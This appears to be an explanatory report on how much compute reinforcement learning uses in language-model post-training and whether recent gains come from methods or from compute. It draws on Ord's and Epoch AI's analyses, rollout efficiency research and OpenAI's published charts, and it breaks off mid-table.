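# The compute cost of reinforcement learning and whether post-training gains are really compute gains

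## How language models are trained, and why the source of their gains matters

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn in two stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next word of a huge body of text. In post-training, developers train the network further to answer questions, write code and work through problems. Since late 2024, much of the improvement in these models has come from one kind of post-training, reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards the attempts that score well. RL uses a lot of computation, or "compute", which researchers count in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), so it is unclear how much of the recent improvement comes from better methods and how much from more compute. The answer matters for predicting how fast AI could advance if AI systems did the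 research themselves with a fixed supply of computer chips.

### Pretraining and its loss

For pretraining, a developer collects a very large corpus of web pages, books and code and breaks it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position in the text, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the network's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that came next in the text.

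Pretraining loss measures how badly the resulting model predicts text that the developer kept out of the training corpus. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next token. The loss is the average, over every token in the test text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. If those probabilities were 1/2 for one token and 1/8 for another, the values would be 0.69 and 2.08, for a loss of about 1.39. The exponential of the loss is called perplexity. Here it is 4, which means that on average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both numbers. Some charts label the loss "log-perplexity".

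Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most other techniques in the field only harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor on enough data. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which develops Claude, also values pretraining loss because it lets researchers forecast how strong a model will be when pretraining ends. But as Kaplan notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), pretraining loss does not depend on the RL stage, so a model can get much better at mathematics through RL while its pretraining loss stays the same.

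### Post-training and reinforcement learning

A pretrained model continues documents. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, since many documents are lists of questions. Post-training is everything developers do to the model after pretraining. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) divides post-training into three methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of good answers. Preference fine-tuning uses comparisons between answers, often by first training a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The third method, and the most important for this report, is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check of the answer determines the reward. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an open post-training project that kept the existing set-up for learning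 from human preferences but replaced the reward model with a function that verifies the result.

The Chinese company DeepSeek described such a training run in unusual detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The run produced a model called R1-Zero by applying RL directly to a pretrained model, without supervised fine-tuning first.

The tasks were mathematics, coding and logic problems whose answers a program could check. At each training step, the model made 16 complete attempts, called rollouts, at each of 32 questions. In each rollout, it wrote out its reasoning and then gave an answer. A rollout could be up to 32,768 tokens long, or up to 65,536 late in training.

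The reward came from simple rules. In mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a fixed place, where a program compared it with the known solution. In coding, a compiler and test cases checked the model's code. Attempts that followed the required format earned a second reward, which had equal weight. The rules did not constrain the content of the reasoning.

For the update, the training algorithm compared each rollout with the others on the same question:

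advantage = (reward of this rollout − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and the only reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm then makes the text of the right attempts more probable and the text of the wrong ones less probable, while limiting how much a single update can change the model.

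DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million rollouts. Over that time the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also got steadily longer, evidently because longer reasoning earned more reward, though DeepSeek had not taught it to write at length.

Opinions differ on what RL adds to a pretrained model. Raschka summarizes pretraining as giving a model knowledge and post-training as letting it access that knowledge. The philosopher Toby Ord gives RL more credit. He objects to how much compute it takes, but writes in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that in other areas of AI it has a record of finding solutions that go beyond anything in the training data.

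### One-off costs and recurring costs

Training compute is what a developer uses once, to produce the model. It includes RL compute, which is the FLOP used to generate rollouts, score them and update the model. Inference compute is what the finished model uses each time someone asks it a question.

The first reasoning models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Ord estimates that RL raised the total cost of training them by something like 1%, while most of their headline results needed about 30 times as much inference compute. He also says that the leading developers already spend more on running models than on training them. If a developer spent $100 million on each, RL would add $1 million to the training cost, and giving every user answers 30 times as long would raise the running cost to $3 billion. In practice, not every question needs such a long answer, but a gain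 that adds little to the cost of training can still make a model expensive to run.

### Reading a logarithmic axis

Charts of capability against compute nearly always use a logarithmic axis for compute, so each equal step along the axis multiplies compute by the same factor, usually ten. A straight line on such a chart means that capability rises by the same amount with each step, but each gain requires ten times as much compute as the one before.

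Small differences in slope therefore have a large effect on how much compute is needed. Suppose one kind of compute adds 20 points to an exam score with every tenfold increase, and another adds 10, giving its line half the slope. Raising the score from 40 to 80 takes two tenfold increases of the first kind, or 100 times the compute, but four of the second, or 10,000 times. Halving the slope squares the multiplier. Ord finds roughly this relation in the charts OpenAI published with its first reasoning model, o1, where the line for RL compute is the shallower one.

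A score cannot go above 100%, so a straight line on any chart of this sort is probably the middle of an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends. The cost of multiplying compute also depends on the starting amount, so increasing a trivial amount ten-thousandfold may be affordable even if increasing an enormous amount tenfold is not.

### Software progress and effective compute

There are two ways to get a better model: use more compute, or make better use of the compute one has. The second is software progress, meaning improvements in algorithms or data that lower the compute needed to reach a given capability. A primer in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, sets out the usual way to measure it. If an old method needed 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach some level of capability and a new one needs 10²⁴, the efficiency gain is 4. Then

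effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

A developer that uses the new method with 10²⁵ FLOP has an effective compute of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, because the old method would have needed that much to produce an equally good model. The formula simplifies by assuming that the efficiency gain is the same at every scale, but for some methods the gain grows with compute.

Suppose that the developer also triples its actual compute, so that effective compute goes up twelvefold. An outsider who sees only the better model cannot tell how much of the gain came from the method and how much from the extra compute. To separate them, the outsider needs to know how much compute the developer used, which developers rarely publish for post-training. The Epoch AI primer offers a guess that software progress runs at around tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, but acknowledges that no published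 estimate fully captures post-training, because data on its compute is lacking. The missing data can also bias estimates. If an analyst counts a model's pretraining compute but leaves out its RL compute, any gains from the RL compute will look like better software.

### From o1 to the end of 2026

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the model's performance rose both with more RL and with more time spent thinking, and it solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, where the company's earlier GPT-4o had solved 12%. DeepSeek published R1 and its recipe in January 2025, and in Lambert's history of the field that is the year when large-scale RL became the centrepiece of post-training. In July 2025 the company xAI launched its model Grok 4 with a chart that suggested RL had used as much compute as pretraining. By the last quarter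 of 2026, on estimates from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that Lambert reproduces, post-training and RL took 55% of the combined compute of Anthropic and OpenAI, up from 5% at the start of 2024. Pretraining's share fell from 67% to 7%. (These are shares of a growing total, so pretraining may have shrunk much less in absolute terms, or not at all.)

RL does not account for everything that improved in those years. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that capabilities began to rise faster around the time reasoning models arrived, but heavier RL, more inference compute and written reasoning were all introduced within the same few months. Pretraining kept improving too. Ord wrote in October 2025 that its scaling had stalled, but figures that OpenAI released in November 2026 suggest the opposite for the period since. They give the loss of 13 of the company's pretrained models on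 a held-out set of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, some seven times faster. The chart plots loss against dates, and Raschka would like to see it plotted against training FLOP. Until someone publishes that version, outsiders cannot tell for pretraining either whether most of the gains came from compute or from method.

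### Ideas or compute

The question matters most for a scenario known as a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI software and progress accelerates without added hardware. Better software makes those systems more capable, or lets more of them run on the same hardware, and either change speeds up the research that improves the software further.

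Automated researchers might produce more post-training gains on existing chips if those gains come from ideas, but not if they come from compute, however good the researchers are, because the number of chips would be fixed. Often the gains will come from both. Training on automatically checked answers was an idea, but it gave developers a productive new way to use compute, and the Epoch AI primer suggests that reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model.

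AI research uses compute for training, inference and experiments, and a fixed stock of chips would constrain each differently. A tenfold larger RL training run has to take its chips from some other use. If automated researchers work better when they reason for 30 times as long, the same chips can run only about a thirtieth as many of them at once. The compute used for experiments is easy to overlook because it isn't counted in the cost of any finished model. Researchers have to test an idea before they can rely on it, and small tests can mislead. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good at small scale but fail to hold up at large scale. If that is typical, a laboratory with many automated researchers and no new chips could have far more ideas than it can test.

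## Why reinforcement learning uses so much compute for what it learns

In pretraining, a model gets feedback on every token it predicts. In RL with automatic checks, it may write 10,000 tokens and then get a single pass or fail. A rough FLOP count shows how much more compute RL uses for the same amount of feedback.

### The FLOP in one step

Let N be the number of parameters, the network's adjustable internal numbers, that a model uses for each token. (Many large models send each token through only part of the network, so N can be much smaller than the total.) Generating a token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N FLOP. Training on a token takes about three times as much, or 6N FLOP. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and the company Thinking Machines, explains that training repeats the calculation used in generation and then does two more of the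 same size, one to carry the error signal back through the network and one to work out how each parameter should change.

In each RL step, the model generates a group of rollouts for each question. For a model with N parameters, generating a 10,000-token rollout takes 20,000N FLOPs. In mathematics, scoring the rollouts and comparing them with the group's average takes almost no compute. Updating the model on the rollouts takes another 60,000N FLOPs each. The total is 80,000N FLOPs per rollout, for one pass-or-fail result. Pretraining takes 6N FLOPs per predicted token, so one RL result takes as much compute as pretraining on about 13,000 tokens.

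Each step of DeepSeek's R1-Zero run had 512 rollouts. If they averaged 10,000 tokens, a step took about 41 million N operations and produced 512 results. The same compute would have pretrained the model on 6.8 million tokens. These figures leave out attention, the part of the calculation in which the model relates each token to the earlier ones. Attention takes more compute per token as the text gets longer, so very long rollouts use more compute than the formula suggests.

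### What a pass or fail can teach

A bit is the amount of information in the result of a fair coin toss. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit, and less if the result was predictable. If the model passes a task with probability p, the average information in a result is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At a pass rate of 50%, this is one bit. At 1%, it is only about 0.08 bits, because the model was almost certain to fail. The table applies the formula to 10,000-token rollouts in groups of 16.

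| Pass rate | Bits per result | FLOP per bit | Groups in which all 16 results agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 80,000N | 0.003% |
| 10% or 90% | 0.47 | 170,000N | 19% |
| 1% or 99% | 0.08 | 990,000N | 85% |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 0.01 | 7,000,000N | 98% |

The last column matters because the algorithm learns only from differences within a group. If all 16 attempts fail, or all 16 pass, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero. Generating the group still takes the full amount of compute, but the model learns nothing from it. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) gives the probability of such a group as pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ for G independent rollouts, where p is the probability that a single rollout passes.

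Low pass rates are a problem even when an attempt succeeds. If only one of 16 attempts succeeds, it gets an advantage of about +3.9, while each failure gets about −0.26, so one lucky guess can shift the model strongly toward similar answers.

The right difficulty also changes during a run, because a question the model answers correctly half the time may be easy for it a week later. A common remedy, from a method called DAPO, is to keep generating groups and discard those whose answers are all right or all wrong until the batch is full. The discarded rollouts still use compute, and their number grows as the model improves.

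The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *bits per sample* that RL depends on pretraining for the same reason. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, an untrained model would complete "The sky is" with "blue" about once in 100,000 tries. In pretraining, the model sees the right answer every time, but in RL it would almost always learn only that its guess was wrong. Patel assumes, from the scaling laws for pretraining, that each tenfold rise in the pass rate takes about the same amount of compute. If so, most of the training needed to turn a random model into a capable one happens at pass rates so low that RL would teach it almost nothing.

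### The argument from bits per FLOP

Ord generalizes this kind of accounting in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. He compares the most that a model could learn per token in pretraining and in RL. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but a model soon learns to predict much of the text, so Ord estimates that about 3 bits per token are left to learn for most of pretraining. A pass-or-fail task with a rollout of more than 10,000 tokens gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. For the hardest agent tasks that models could manage in 2025, he guesses a million output tokens per attempt, or a millionth of a bit per token. He concludes that RL reduces the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. This argument is separate from his 10,000-fold estimate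 from OpenAI's charts, which is about benchmark scores.

The figure of 3 bits per token may be too high. Ord checks it against GPT-4, which he takes to have about 10¹² parameters and 10¹³ training tokens. If each parameter stores about 30 bits, the model could store 3 bits per token. But Thinking Machines cites experiments on synthetic data in which networks stored only about 2 bits per parameter, which would reduce this to 0.2 bits per token. The gap would then be a factor of about 2,000 for a 10,000-token rollout and 200,000 for a million-token one, both within Ord's range.

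Thinking Machines also reasoned from bits per rollout. If a model learns at most about one bit from each rollout, even a tiny low-rank adapter should have room for everything it learns from RL. A low-rank adapter keeps the model's original parameters fixed and adds to each large matrix the product of two thin matrices, which are the only parts trained. Thinking Machines trained the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1 on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 rollouts each, so at one bit per rollout the model could learn at most about 320,000 bits. The smallest adapter, with 3 million parameters, reached the same peak accuracy as training the whole model. When models were instead fine-tuned on large sets of example answers, small adapters ran out of capacity and did worse than full training. By the same count, the entire R1-Zero run supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or about two-thirds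 of a megabyte.

This limit comes from the type of algorithm. The text of a rollout determines which changes to the model are possible, and the reward determines only their size and direction. An algorithm that also trained the model to predict how its environment responds might learn much more from each rollout.

### Why a few bits can be enough

A model can learn few bits from RL and still gain a lot of useful capability. Ord acknowledges that his figures are only ceilings, and that much of what a model learns in pretraining is of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty online comment. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post that replies to Ord and Patel, adds that RL often produces strong gains in as few as ten steps. With R1-Zero's batch size and 10,000-token rollouts, ten steps would use as much compute as pretraining on 68 million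 tokens. DeepSeek pretrained the underlying model on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 200,000 times as many. Another 68 million would hardly have changed it. So early RL on a strong model can use much less compute than pretraining per unit of useful capability, even though it uses much more per bit.

The post's explanation is that pretraining spreads its feedback over every token, most of which have little to do with whether an answer is right, while the single bit from RL indicates exactly whether it is right. As evidence, the post notes that fine-tuning a model on its own successful rollouts works less well than RL, even though it gives the model feedback on every token.

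RL also trains a model on its own mistakes. *On-Policy Distillation* (Thinking Machines, 2025) compares imitation to watching a chess grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions where a novice gets stuck. A model that learns only by imitating a better one may not learn to recover from errors the better one never makes, and in a long answer an early error can lead to more.

An experiment at Meta shows how small a useful change to a model can be. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) trained only 13 numbers (26 bytes) in an adapter for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. RL raised the model's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 76% to 91%, while fine-tuning an adapter of the same size on example solutions raised it to only 83%.

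Such a small change can't contain much mathematics, so the model must have had most of the ability already. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. On harder tests, training 196 parameters gave one Qwen model 87% of the average gain from training all its parameters, but gave a version specialized in mathematics less than a third.

The replies therefore don't refute an important part of Ord's argument. A few bits of information can help a lot when the model is already close to solving the task, but they can't replace the broad knowledge that comes from pretraining. Ord hypothesizes that the drawback of RL will be a lack of breadth, with models improving on the tasks developers train them on and gaining less elsewhere.

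### Long tasks, slow generation and idle chips

Developers increasingly use RL to train agents, which are models that work on a task over many turns. For instance, to fix a bug, an agent may read some files, edit one, run the tests, read the error messages and try again, and it may get a reward only at the end. Every turn makes the rollout longer, and the model also has to process each command's output. Ord based his guess of a million output tokens on tests in which OpenAI's o3 could use about 16 million tokens per task, including input. With that allowance, o3 passed half of the tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. At a million output tokens, a single result takes 8 million N, a hundred times as much compute as with a 10,000-token rollout.

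The FLOP count also understates how long RL occupies the chips. A model generates a rollout one token at a time, and for each token the chip fetches the model's parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. When the model trains on a text, the whole text already exists, so the chip can fetch a parameter once and use it on many tokens.

*Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (Iso, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) timed each stage of an RL step with an 8-billion-parameter model. Generating the rollouts took 134 of the step's 185 seconds. The system then runs the finished rollouts through the model again to recalculate each token's probability. This took only 18 seconds, although it requires roughly the same arithmetic as generating them.

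R1-Zero shows a similar gap. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), R1-Zero's RL took 100,000 GPU-hours (a GPU is the kind of chip used for most AI training), or 3.75% as many as pretraining. By the formula above, 5.3 million rollouts of 10,000 tokens would have needed only about 0.5% as many FLOP as pretraining. Longer rollouts alone can't explain the difference, because they would have had to average nearly 80,000 tokens and the limit was 65,536. Attention and other differences between the two runs probably explain some of it, but slow generation and waiting are likely to explain much of the rest.

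The waiting happens because rollouts differ in length and, in the simplest set-up, the update can't begin until the last one has finished. *Heddle* (2026) found that the slowest agent rollout took more than four times as long as the median one, leaving many chips idle or nearly idle in the meantime. Extra chips don't help much, since each rollout still has to be generated one token at a time. In an experiment on software tasks, *PEARL* (2026) found that rollouts took 81.8% of the running time even with four times as many GPUs generating them as training on them.

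Asynchronous training removes much of this waiting. One set of chips generates rollouts continuously while another trains on whichever have finished, as in the system *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes. But some rollouts then come from an older version of the model, which can make training unstable if the versions differ too much. Khatri and colleagues got the best results by letting training run up to eight updates ahead of generation. This kind of set-up reached about the same final performance as a more conventional one, with less compute.

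### Making rollouts cheaper

Much recent work on making RL more efficient tries to speed up generation. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass, keeping only those that fit its own probabilities. When done exactly, this method doesn't change the probability distribution of the main model's output. Iso and colleagues used it to make generation 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast and the whole RL step 1.35 to 1.41 times as fast. A simpler drafting method made generation slower because checking the drafts took more time than they saved. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), which describes a model for scientific work, reports speedups of about 2 times for generation and 1.7 times overall in large training runs. *BubbleSpec* (2026) drafts tokens for later steps on chips that are waiting for slow rollouts to finish.

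Speculative decoding saves chip time but not FLOP, because the main model still processes every token and also checks drafts that it rejects. It also speeds up only generation, so in the run where generation took 134 of the step's 185 seconds, even instant generation would have made the step only 3.6 times as fast.

*ROSE* (2026) borrowed GPUs that normally serve users, which multiplied average throughput by 1.31 to 1.46. This adds GPUs to the run, so a developer with a fixed number of them gains only while the borrowed ones would otherwise be idle.

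Other methods do reduce the FLOP, by generating fewer tokens. Gholipour and colleagues describe several in their survey:

- GRESO uses a question's past results to skip it when all the attempts are likely to agree. It needed up to 3.35 times fewer rollouts for about the same accuracy.
- KGPS also tracks how pass rates change as the model learns, and used 83% fewer rollouts than generating groups and discarding the uniform ones.
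- ESPO stops attempts that seem likely to fail, which cut the tokens generated by more than 20%. It scored 46.3% on the 2024 AIME, against 42.4% when the researchers stopped the same share of attempts at random, so it mattered which attempts they stopped.
- DeepScaleR began with a limit of about 8,000 tokens per rollout and raised it in stages to 24,000. It took about 3,800 GPU-hours, against an estimated 70,000 for training at full length throughout.

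Multiplying these savings together would be a mistake because different methods often remove the same waste. A twofold gain over a slow system may also be worth less than a 1.3-fold gain over a well-tuned one. Only 12 of the 80 methods in the survey have measurements of both faster execution and less rollout work for the same learning. Combining methods can still help. TailSieve ran 1.67 times as fast when it handled long rollouts separately, and 2.59 times as fast when it also used speculative decoding on them.

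### Getting more from each rollout

A single pass or fail at the end of a rollout carries at most one bit, however little compute the rollout uses. Partial credit can raise this limit, for example by rewarding a program for each test it passes. Ord notes that a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, but he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits.

A stronger model can provide much denser feedback. In on-policy distillation, the student model writes a rollout and a teacher model scores each token by how likely the teacher would have been to write it. The student still learns from its own mistakes, but the scores show where in the rollout they happened. Thinking Machines cites Qwen3 results for a small model that started at 55% on the 2024 AIME. RL raised its score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in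 1,800 GPU-hours. The comparison leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, and a developer trying to surpass the best existing model may not have a stronger one to use as a teacher.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) avoids the need for a separate teacher. When a program written by the model crashes, the method adds the error message to the model's input and recomputes the probability of each token in the original attempt. If the error was a division by zero on line 73, the tokens that caused it become less probable, and training moves the model towards these new probabilities. Recomputing them takes one extra pass over the text, which is much faster than generating a new rollout. On competitive programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter model reached 48.8% with this method and 41.2% with an improved version of standard RL. The method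 matched the final score of the improved standard RL with a quarter of the rollouts.

Token-by-token feedback can also be misleading, because a choice that looks reasonable at the time may cause problems much later. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves that some such methods can settle on a strategy worse than the best available. It proposes an alternative, DistIL, where later disagreements between teacher and student also affect the feedback on earlier choices. In tests on science, coding and difficult mathematics, DistIL did better than both standard RL and the self-distillation method of Hübotter and colleagues.

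## Returns to RL compute in the published charts of reasoning models

The information in a pass-or-fail result limits what RL can teach a model, but it doesn't determine how much the model improves at its tasks. The best public evidence on that improvement comes from a few charts that OpenAI released with its reasoning models. In October 2025 Ord used them to estimate how quickly scores rise with RL compute, and a month later revised the analysis in a paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* He concluded that RL compute has to grow 10,000-fold to produce the same gain as a 100-fold increase in inference compute.

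### Two slopes and a factor of 10,000

OpenAI announced o1 with two charts of the model's accuracy on AIME, the mathematics competition. One plots accuracy against RL compute and the other against inference compute. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic and cover a factor of about 100, and the points on each chart lie close to a straight line.

On Ord's reading, 100 times more inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to about 80%, while 100 times more RL compute raised it from about 33% to about 66%. That is 30 points per tenfold increase in inference compute and 16.5 points per tenfold increase in RL compute. He treats the RL rate as half the inference rate, so a gain of 60 points takes 10,000 times more RL compute, compared with 100 times more inference compute.

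The second slope is a little more than half the first. At 16.5 points per tenfold increase, a gain of 60 points takes about 4,300 times the compute. That factor would be about 1,750 if the RL line rose by 37 points rather than 33, and about 14,000 if it rose by 29. The o1 charts are too imprecise to support much more than an estimate of "thousands of times."

The inference slope, at least, seems fairly typical. Ord finds nearly the same slope for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on another version of AIME, and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a test of visual puzzles. He adds that some models level off below 80% on some benchmarks or improve more slowly.

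### Checks against o3 and GPT-5

OpenAI showed a longer training curve when it launched o3 in April 2025. The curve covers three tenfold increases in compute for o1 and a fourth for o3. Across all four, accuracy on a version of AIME rises from about 26% to 88%, an average of 15.5 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% takes about 7,400 times as much compute, which is close to Ord's figure.

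The presenters didn't explain which compute the chart measures. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* argues that it is most likely RL compute. The earliest version of o1 on the chart had 10,000 times less compute than o3 but still scored about 25%. A model with 10,000 times less total training compute would probably have solved almost nothing.

As another check, Ord compares how many tokens different models need to reach the same score. If RL has half the slope of inference, ten times as much RL should raise scores about as much as using three times as many tokens (the square root of ten is 3.2). OpenAI's charts show o1 needing about three times as many tokens as o3, which fits. They also show o3 needing about three times as many as GPT-5 on two other benchmarks, SWE-bench (real software bugs) and GPQA Diamond (hard science questions). That would also fit if GPT-5 had ten times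 o3's RL compute, but Ord infers that increase from the pattern itself, so this comparison is a weak test.

Comparisons between successive models also mix the effects of compute and method. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, which removes one difference. But OpenAI probably improved its algorithms and the problems it trained on between models. If so, part of o3's lead over o1 came from those improvements, and ten times more RL compute alone would have been worth less than a threefold increase in tokens.

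### Epoch AI's objections

Epoch AI's reply to Ord, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026), agrees that when a model can do a task at all, extra inference compute often improves its results more efficiently than extra RL does. It also suggests that Ord may underrate inference, because he mostly considers longer reasoning and leaves out other techniques, such as generating many answers and picking the best.

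It questions the figure of 10,000 because OpenAI removed the numbers from the axes of the o1 charts, the charts have few points, and scaling trends often depend on details that outsiders can't see. Ord's revised paper partly addresses the missing numbers by reproducing a later version of the charts with relative labels. These labels confirm that each axis covers a factor of about 100, but they don't show how much compute OpenAI used. The shortage of points is harder to fix. The longest curve covers four tenfold increases, and it comes from one company and one kind of mathematics problem.

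A more serious objection is that the slope comes from an early recipe. RL was a small part of the cost of training o1 and o3, so OpenAI had little reason to make it efficient. Epoch AI expects that better algorithms, and especially better and more varied training problems, have steepened the slope since then. Some newer recipes have steeper slopes in small experiments. Developers have also put much of their later effort into using RL in new domains, and gains there wouldn't appear on a chart of mathematics scores.

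RL can also make new tasks possible. Epoch AI points to long software tasks that earlier models couldn't complete with any amount of inference compute, so the gain from RL on such tasks can't be expressed as an equivalent increase in inference compute. But Ord and Epoch AI agree that RL achieves much of this by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, so the user still has to pay for the extra tokens.

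### From 10,000 to a million

Ord then makes a bolder estimate. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute than the one before. How much more RL compute would give a similar gain? None of the charts compares the two directly, so he goes by way of inference. He takes 100 times more pretraining compute to be worth 1,000 times more inference compute, or 1.5 tenfold increases in inference for each one in pretraining. RL then needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference:

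2 × 1.5 × 2 = 6 tenfold increases, or 1,000,000 times more RL compute

Ord calls this an educated guess. The doubling has the same weaknesses as the o1 and o3 charts. The figure of 1.5 is weaker still, because one of the two sources he cites for it is about board games.

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 small neural networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. The networks used AlphaZero, a method that learns by playing against itself and searches through possible moves before choosing one. Jones varied the size of the search from 1 to 512 positions and found that ten times more training compute could replace about fifteen times more search. At that rate, 100 times more training compute could replace about 225 times more inference, rather than 1,000.

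A bigger problem with using this result is that the Hex networks had no pretraining. All their training was RL, so Jones measured a trade-off between RL and inference. Ten times more RL had the same effect as fifteen times more inference in Hex, but only about three times more in the o1 charts. Hex may be a poor guide to language models. If it is a good one, the low returns in OpenAI's charts come from how developers have applied RL to language models, and better methods might raise them.

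Ord's other source is a 2023 review by Villalobos and Atkinson, and Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces the review's results. The rate at which training compute can replace inference compute varies widely with the technique. Training a smaller model for longer uses up to 1.2 orders of magnitude more training compute to save 0.7 orders of magnitude of inference compute. Generating many answers, when they take little compute to check, uses up to 6 orders of magnitude more inference compute to save 3 of training compute. As a rule of thumb, Villalobos and Atkinson expect one order of magnitude of training compute to replace "somewhat more than" one of inference compute. They give no rate for chain of thought, the written reasoning that models like o1 depend on.

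Newer data covers reasoning models. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares models trained with about 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, the 10²⁴ group needed 1.6 million tokens and the 10²⁵ group needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla describes the gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but it is a factor of about 14, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. If the 10²⁴ models were also smaller, they used less compute per token, so the gap in inference FLOP would be narrower than the gap in tokens.

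The table shows how much the answer depends on this rate. The last column keeps Ord's assumption that RL needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute as inference.

| Source of the rate | Tenfold increases in inference per tenfold increase in training | Inference equal to 100 times more pretraining | RL equal to 100 times more pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for one | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
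| Ruiloba Portilla, from the token counts | 1.16 | 210 | 43,000 |
| Jones, treating RL on Hex as pretraining | 1.18 | 225 | 51,000 |
| Ord | 1.5 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Many answers, cheaply checked | 2 | 10,000 | 100,000,000 |

Ord wrote in an earlier essay, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), that a tenfold increase in inference is often worth between half an order of magnitude and a full order of magnitude of pretraining. That range covers the whole table. The figure of a million is one value in a range from ten thousand to a hundred million, and the evidence from Hex and GPQA Diamond favours the lower part.

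### Why RL might have a shallow slope

Ord wrote that the poor returns fit with how little information RL gets per FLOP. In a forum discussion of his essay, one commenter replied that a constant inefficiency can't explain a shallow slope, and Ord agreed. If RL always needed 10,000 times more compute than pretraining to make the same progress, its line on a logarithmic chart would lie further to the right but be just as steep. For the slope to be shallower, RL has to become less efficient as training continues.

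Rollouts that lengthen during training would flatten a plot of score against log compute. R1-Zero's answers lengthened from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 training steps, roughly in proportion to the number of steps. If the compute cost of each step grows in proportion to n, the number of steps so far, the total grows in proportion to n², so a hundred times more compute allows only ten times more steps. If the score rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, its slope against log compute is half what it would be with rollouts of constant length. More generally, if length grows as nᵏ, the slope is divided by k + 1.

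The commenter also expected models to overfit when developers expand RL compute faster than their supply of training problems. Developers could avoid that by spending more on problems, and they will have more reason to do so as RL gets expensive. Overall, the commenter guessed that RL needs 1.5 to 2 times as many tenfold increases in compute as pretraining for the same gain, compared with Ord's figure of 3 times as many. A gain the size of a GPT step would then take 1,000 to 10,000 times more RL compute, rather than the million times more that Ord's figure implies.

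Both figures are guesses, but the difference between them is large in practice. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that training compute was growing about fourfold a year. Once RL makes up most of training compute, a thousandfold increase in RL compute at that pace would take five years, a ten-thousandfold increase almost seven, and a millionfold increase ten. A hundredfold increase in pretraining compute would take a little over three years.

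### The low starting base

If returns to RL are so poor, why did reasoning models improve so quickly? Ord's answer is that RL started from almost nothing. When RL compute equals a fraction s of pretraining compute, a tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total cost of training by

(1 + 10s) ÷ (1 + s)

| RL compute, relative to pretraining | After a tenfold increase | Total training cost multiplies by |
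|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 1.01 |
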